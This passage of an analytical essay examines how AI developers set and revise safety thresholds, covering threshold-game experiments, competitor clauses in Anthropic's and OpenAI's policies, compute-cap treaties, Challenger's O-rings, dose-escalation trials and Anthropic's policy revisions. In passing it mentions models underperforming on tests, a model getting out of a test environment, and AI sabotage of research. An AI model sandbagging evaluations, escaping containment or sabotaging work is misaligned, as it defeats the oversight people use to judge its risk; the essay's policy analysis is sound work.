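Barrett told Climate Central that countries will have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the threshold falls to near zero. But under the formula, the range of uncertainty that cooperation can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, players could sustain cooperation even with a threshold between 100 and 200. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". AI might be such a case if everybody believed that crossing the line could kill millions. But a company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested, which limits the company's loss however much the world loses. Everyone buying nothing is also always a stable outcome in the game, because no player can save the group alone.

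The game is too optimistic in two ways. Players' chips are added together, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one, but a single AI developer that goes past the danger line without safeguards may be enough to cause the harm, however cautious the others are. The students also knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. Nobody knows the probabilities for AI, and experiments have found that uncertainty has a particularly severe effect when players don't know them.

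However, the students each made one decision without seeing what the others were doing, whereas the few leading AI developers make decisions every few months and can see one another's releases. Early signals of willingness to contribute and to share the burden fairly also helped groups cope with an uncertain threshold. The games are therefore better evidence for the incentive, which is a matter of arithmetic, than for how often AI companies would fail to cooperate.

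*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### Clauses about competitors

Companies have responded to competition by making some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause requiring the company to announce any change and keep its safeguards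 stricter than the rival's.

The argument for letting a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that, if anyone can get the same dangerous help from the rival's model, withholding it burdens legitimate users and barely slows an attacker. The argument against is that the least careful developer ends up setting the standard, since even a promise to stay a little stricter than the worst rival gets weaker whenever that rival does. A company may also misjudge a rival's protections because it can't inspect them, and it has a commercial reason to underrate them.

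Marginal risk analysis applies the same reasoning to a single release by asking how much risk a company's model adds to what other models already pose. This is the right question for one decision if rivals' behaviour is fixed, but it goes wrong when every company asks it. If each company allows itself to release a model two levels beyond the best one available, fifteen releases, each adding only two levels, take the industry from level 40 on the invented scale to level 70, the best guess for the danger line.

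Anthropic's current policy tries to limit this problem through disclosure and approval requirements, which make the upward drift visible but don't stop it. If the company decides that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

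Version 3 also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if rivals did less, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic makes three conditional promises:

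| Situation | Promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate its research, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

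GovAI welcomes the company's honesty and thinks the last of these promises could encourage companies to compete on safety. But it worries that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. It also argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

The promises to delay don't cover the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to. If every company made the same conditional promises, they could all end up with strong safeguards or all with weak ones, and either way no company would have broken a promise. Better evidence about what rivals are doing would make strong safeguards more likely, because Anthropic's second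 promise applies only when it has strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

A shared minimum standard is the least demanding kind of agreement. The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 are meant as minimum standards, so a company can still be more cautious. Meeting a minimum standard doesn't put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors must meet it too. But companies agree most easily on what the least cautious of them already accepts, so a negotiated standard will probably include little safety margin.

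In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted company frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That month OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for national rules covering only the few best-resourced developers, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that developers should slow down if they can't otherwise meet a safety standard.

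The perplexity limits that Pachocki proposed in November would hold until developers understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. Stanciuc reports that companies would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. OpenAI also published its models' perplexity scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the latest models score below 0.8.

OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November that limits on superintelligence could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first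 limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In Barrett and Dannenberg's terms, this is a proposal for the group, and the experiments show that such a proposal achieves little on its own.

The most cautious proposals would cap training compute by treaty. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The researchers chose compute because inspectors can track the specialised chips that large training runs need, which matters when the parties don't trust one another. The low cap also provides some margin for better training methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. Because these improvements would eventually make any fixed cap too high, the draft restricts research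 towards superintelligence as well.

Such a cap would ban many models that are probably harmless, and compute remains a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's leaders want limits too, but they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which this treaty would largely prevent. A cap below the level of existing models is hard to justify by the cost-ratio rule, unless one doubts that those models are safe or expects better methods to make the same compute more dangerous. The drafters concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

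### Agreeing on a line without finding the real one

If the players facing a threshold between 100 and 200 had agreed to buy 20 chips each and to fine anyone €1 for every missing chip, the group would have avoided the loss without learning where the threshold was. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns at least €0.05 to its buyer, so buying it would have been better than paying the fine, whatever the other players did.

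The fine deters cheating, which an uncertain threshold fails to do. It can be small compared with the catastrophe, since it only has to exceed what a player gains by cheating. But it would enforce an agreement on 15 chips each just as firmly, and that agreement leaves an even chance of disaster. Even if everyone cooperates, the agreed line may be in the wrong place, so the parties also need a safety margin.

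Developers who share a tripwire also have to treat a breach of it as serious in itself. A developer slightly past the tripwire can say, often correctly, that it is probably still well short of the danger line. If the others accept that excuse, they will again be competing under an uncertain threshold.

Climate policy shows that agreeing on a limit does not ensure the action needed to meet it. Governments recognised a limit of 2°C of warming in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 but left emission cuts voluntary, and their pledges fell far short of what the limit required. The later Paris Agreement has two benchmarks, "well below" 2°C and ideally 1.5°C. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell attribute the use of two benchmarks to deep uncertainty about where the danger begins.

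Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators wanted scientists to supply the threshold because a limit chosen by politicians would not be credible. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) warns that talk of tipping points leads people to confuse policy benchmarks with properties of the climate. For AI, it would be safer to admit from the start that the tripwire is a convention, because a tripwire presented as the real danger line loses its authority as soon as a model passes it harmlessly.

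The Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so each country did better by joining as long as the others did. Governments could similarly deny advanced chips or access to their markets to AI developers that don't accept the shared tripwire. This would work only if most of the countries that make the chips and buy the services took part.

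Any penalty also requires a breach that outsiders can detect. Inspectors can check training compute more easily than a model's ability to help with a weapon, especially if the model can underperform in tests. Perplexity falls in between, because a company can measure it during training but others need access to the model to confirm the result. It also mainly tracks the first stage of training, so a model can gain dangerous skills later without much change in the score. The parties may therefore have to choose a measure they can verify over one that tracks danger more closely, and set the tripwire lower to allow for the extra error.

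## How can a threshold be revised without using up its margin?

A developer that sets a tripwire before it knows much should expect to move it later. Suppose a developer sets its tripwire at 50 on the invented scale because its best guess for the danger line is 70. A model reaches 55, nothing bad happens, and the developer moves the tripwire to 60. The next model reaches 65, again without harm, and the developer moves the tripwire to 70. Each increase looked modest, but together they have used up the margin of 20, and nobody has learned what happens at 70.

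A harmless model at 55 rules out a danger line below 55, provided that any harm would have shown up by then and no safeguard was preventing it. By the cost-ratio rule, this can justify a tripwire just above 55. To set it at 60, the company would need something more, such as evidence that the danger line is further away than it thought. It could also narrow the elicitation gap or reduce the overshoot, so that the margin has less to cover.

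### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Two NASA engineers had urged a redesign of the joint in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew. NASA kept the design, and by 1985 inspectors regularly found O-ring damage after flights.

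Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, describes how officials came to accept damage to the O-rings. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials reviewing whether Challenger was safe to fly concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

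A safety factor is meaningful only if the part works as designed. The space shuttle's O-rings did not, because they were not supposed to erode at all. Feynman compares them to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but its design has failed, so the uncracked two-thirds of the beam can't be counted as a safety factor.

The officials also had no reason to think that the next erosion would be as shallow as the last. They relied on a formula fitted to earlier data, but some of the data points were twice what it predicted. A predicted erosion of one-third could easily be two-thirds, which would cut the supposed factor of three to 1.5. Gas had also blown past rings with little or no erosion, so the depth of erosion didn't reliably measure how close a ring was to failing. The earlier flight had launched at 53°F, but Challenger launched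 at about 36°F, when the rubber was stiffer and slower to seal the joint.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this pattern the normalization of deviance. People see a departure from what they expected, decide that it is acceptable, and then use it as the baseline for judging the next one. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so a company can't rely on people following its procedures to prevent the same thing.

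Feynman found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A limit of half that, about 690 seconds, would have followed the spirit of the rule, but NASA set it at 1,375.

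Its defenders pointed out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and that half of 3,800 is 1,900. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials also argued that a crack was only a maintenance problem and that an engine had failed only if a blade broke off, which had never happened. Feynman conceded that the argument might be right, but doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast the cracks grew.

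### Raising the dose one step at a time

Drug developers also raise doses from levels that have done no harm, but they write the rules for doing so before anyone takes the drug. The trial's protocol fixes the doses, the waiting time between them and the results that will stop the trial. Since the TGN1412 disaster, one volunteer commonly receives a new dose before the others do. Researchers need approval from an ethics committee, and usually a regulator, to go higher than the protocol allows, but they can stop at any time without approval.

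Cancer trials have traditionally used a rule called the 3+3 design. The steps between doses often shrink as the dose rises, for example from 10 mg to 20, 33, 50 and 70. The protocol defines which side effects are severe enough to count against a dose, and the rule works as follows:

- Three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
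- If one of the three has a severe side effect, three more patients receive the same dose. If none of those three is affected, the trial moves up.
- If two or more patients at a dose are affected, the trial stops going up, and researchers usually recommend a lower dose.

If a dose causes severe side effects in a share *p* of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

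| Patients the dose severely affects | Chance that the trial moves past it |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The design errs in both directions because its groups are too small. It has about a one-in-six chance of moving past a dose that severely affects half of all patients. If each of a drug's first four doses severely affects only 10 percent of patients, about one trial in three will still stop at one of them. By the formula for harmless doses, three unaffected patients are compatible with a rate of harm of up to 63 percent.

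The rule also ignores what happened at other doses, and it usually counts only side effects in the first few weeks, so it misses those that appear later. Many patients receive doses too low to help them. A newer method, continual reassessment, fits a curve to the results from every patient so far and picks the dose whose predicted rate of side effects is closest to a chosen target. It uses the data better, but it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

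An AI developer could copy the procedure more easily than the statistics. It can't choose a model's capability as precisely as a doctor measures a dose, but it can control access by moving a model from isolated tests to staff, then to vetted customers, then to the public. It could set a waiting period for each step and decide beforehand what would stop it from taking the next one.

Cancer researchers find the dose limit by making a few patients ill. A developer can't do the same when the harm is a catastrophe, so it has to stop at near misses, such as a model getting out of a test environment. OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June 2026. A stopping rule written in advance could have meant that the decision wasn't left to them.

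### How Anthropic has revised its thresholds

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which makes its revisions easier to check than most. Some were small or had a plausible reason. In October 2024, for example, the company stopped treating an early ability to self-replicate as a trigger for level 3 safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further tests. It said it no longer thought the ability, at the level first considered, called for those safeguards.

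It also dropped a 2023 promise to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 without a public definition of level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic logged the decision under March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels.

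On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard. The policy, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", now excluded every insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that amateurs seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees were in a position to steal it. For automated research, its concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

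Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. Criminal hackers also often break in through an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders could mean weaker protection against outsiders. The timing led some to suspect that the security Anthropic had ready did not meet the old standard, though no public evidence settles this. The change left the capability threshold where it was but lowered the security standard, because the safeguards now had to stop fewer kinds of thief.

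The change to the AI research threshold was larger. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks earlier, the company had repeated that it was getting harder to rule out a model reaching that threshold. Anthropic kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Its announcement gives general reasons for rewriting the policy, such as ambiguous test results and slow government action, but no separate reason for removing the lower threshold. GovAI points out that the company also dropped its commitment to write a case for safety when a model reached that level.

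Two later clarifications made the remaining threshold harder to reach. The February wording could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools kept it steady, that doubling would not count toward the threshold. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might simply continue. It also added a second way for a model to cross the threshold, by replacing the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, which makes the threshold more cautious.

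In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February version covered models that could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The new version covers models that can substitute for a scarce, world-leading specialist, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19.

| What the model can do | Possible harm | Crossed in February wording? | Crossed in May wording? |
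| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help, but not replace a specialist | Like COVID-19 | No | No |
| Significantly help, but not replace a specialist | Far worse | Yes | No |
| Replace a specialist | Like COVID-19 | No | Yes |
| Replace a specialist | Far worse | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic said that the change would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described it as a clarification and not a substantive revision. But two of the four cases in the table changed, which suggests that the revision was substantive. A model must now give more help to meet the threshold, though the harm that could follow need not be as severe. A model will probably be able to help a team before it can replace a specialist, so the safeguards for the very worst weapons now start later.

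Anthropic's new wording does protect the margin in one way, by comparing a model's help with what a team could do using the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison were with last year's models, each new model might seem to add only a little, just as each eroded O-ring seemed normal compared with the one before.

### Did anyone rely on the old commitments?

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, thinks that AI changes too fast for anyone to write good rigid commitments years ahead. A company bound by a bad rule may follow its wording, neglect more useful safeguards and turn people against safety rules in general. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. He had always seen the 2023 policy as a first version. It took him about a year to get the rewrite through, which he offers as evidence that the company can't revise its policy whenever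 it likes.

Critics answer that people had relied on the old version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly rebuked a sceptic, saying the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the policy was rewritten, Hubinger maintained that he had only described where the lines were and had not said they would never move. Mowshowitz thinks breaking such promises will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments.

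The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thinks the company should be held accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its word. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the old policy.

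A company could meet much of both concerns by committing to a procedure for changing its thresholds. Even if it can't predict how AI will develop, it can promise to give notice of a change, publish its evidence and let outsiders check that evidence. People who rely on a threshold would then know how it could change, even if they couldn't know what the new threshold would be.

### Tests for a legitimate revision

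A company that raises a threshold should have new evidence about the danger line, or about one of the errors that the margin covers. Understanding why a capability is harmless is better evidence than another harmless release, just as understanding the O-ring erosion would have helped NASA more than another safe shuttle landing. Anthropic's change to its AI research threshold meets this standard poorly. The main new evidence in February 2026 was that the company could no longer easily show that its models were below the threshold, which suggested that the models had moved closer to it but was not evidence that it had been too low.

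The company should also publish its reasons before it evaluates the model that the change will affect. Otherwise it will already know which answer would be convenient. Anthropic almost certainly had test results for Opus 4 eight days before its release. A change that comes too late can apply to the next model instead. A company can also ask whether it would make the same change if its best model were nowhere near the threshold. Changes that make a policy stricter can take effect at once, as when researchers stop a drug trial. Anthropic has slightly loosened its commitment to give notice. In 2025 it promised to publish changes before they took effect, but its July 2026 policy lets it publish them on the same day.

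Outside review is the weakest point in Anthropic's procedure. The company's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy requires no independent technical review of a new threshold. External reviewers can examine Anthropic's risk reports, but the policy requires this only if the trust asks for it, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. Raising that threshold therefore also delays compulsory outside review, unless the trust requests one. A reviewer of a proposed change could start by checking which models the old wording would have covered and the new wording would miss.

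Having several tiers makes a bad revision less dangerous. Suppose a company starts close monitoring at 45, restricts access at 55 and pauses at 65. If it wrongly raises the middle tier to 64, monitoring still starts at 45 and may reveal a near miss in time. If its only tripwire were at 55 and it raised that to 64, it would do nothing until 64. Mild early responses also give staff less reason to want a tier moved. Anthropic gave up some of this protection when it removed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Its new sabotage threshold, which applies as soon as sabotage is plausible, restores part of it. At that point, though, the company itself commits only to reporting on its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk.
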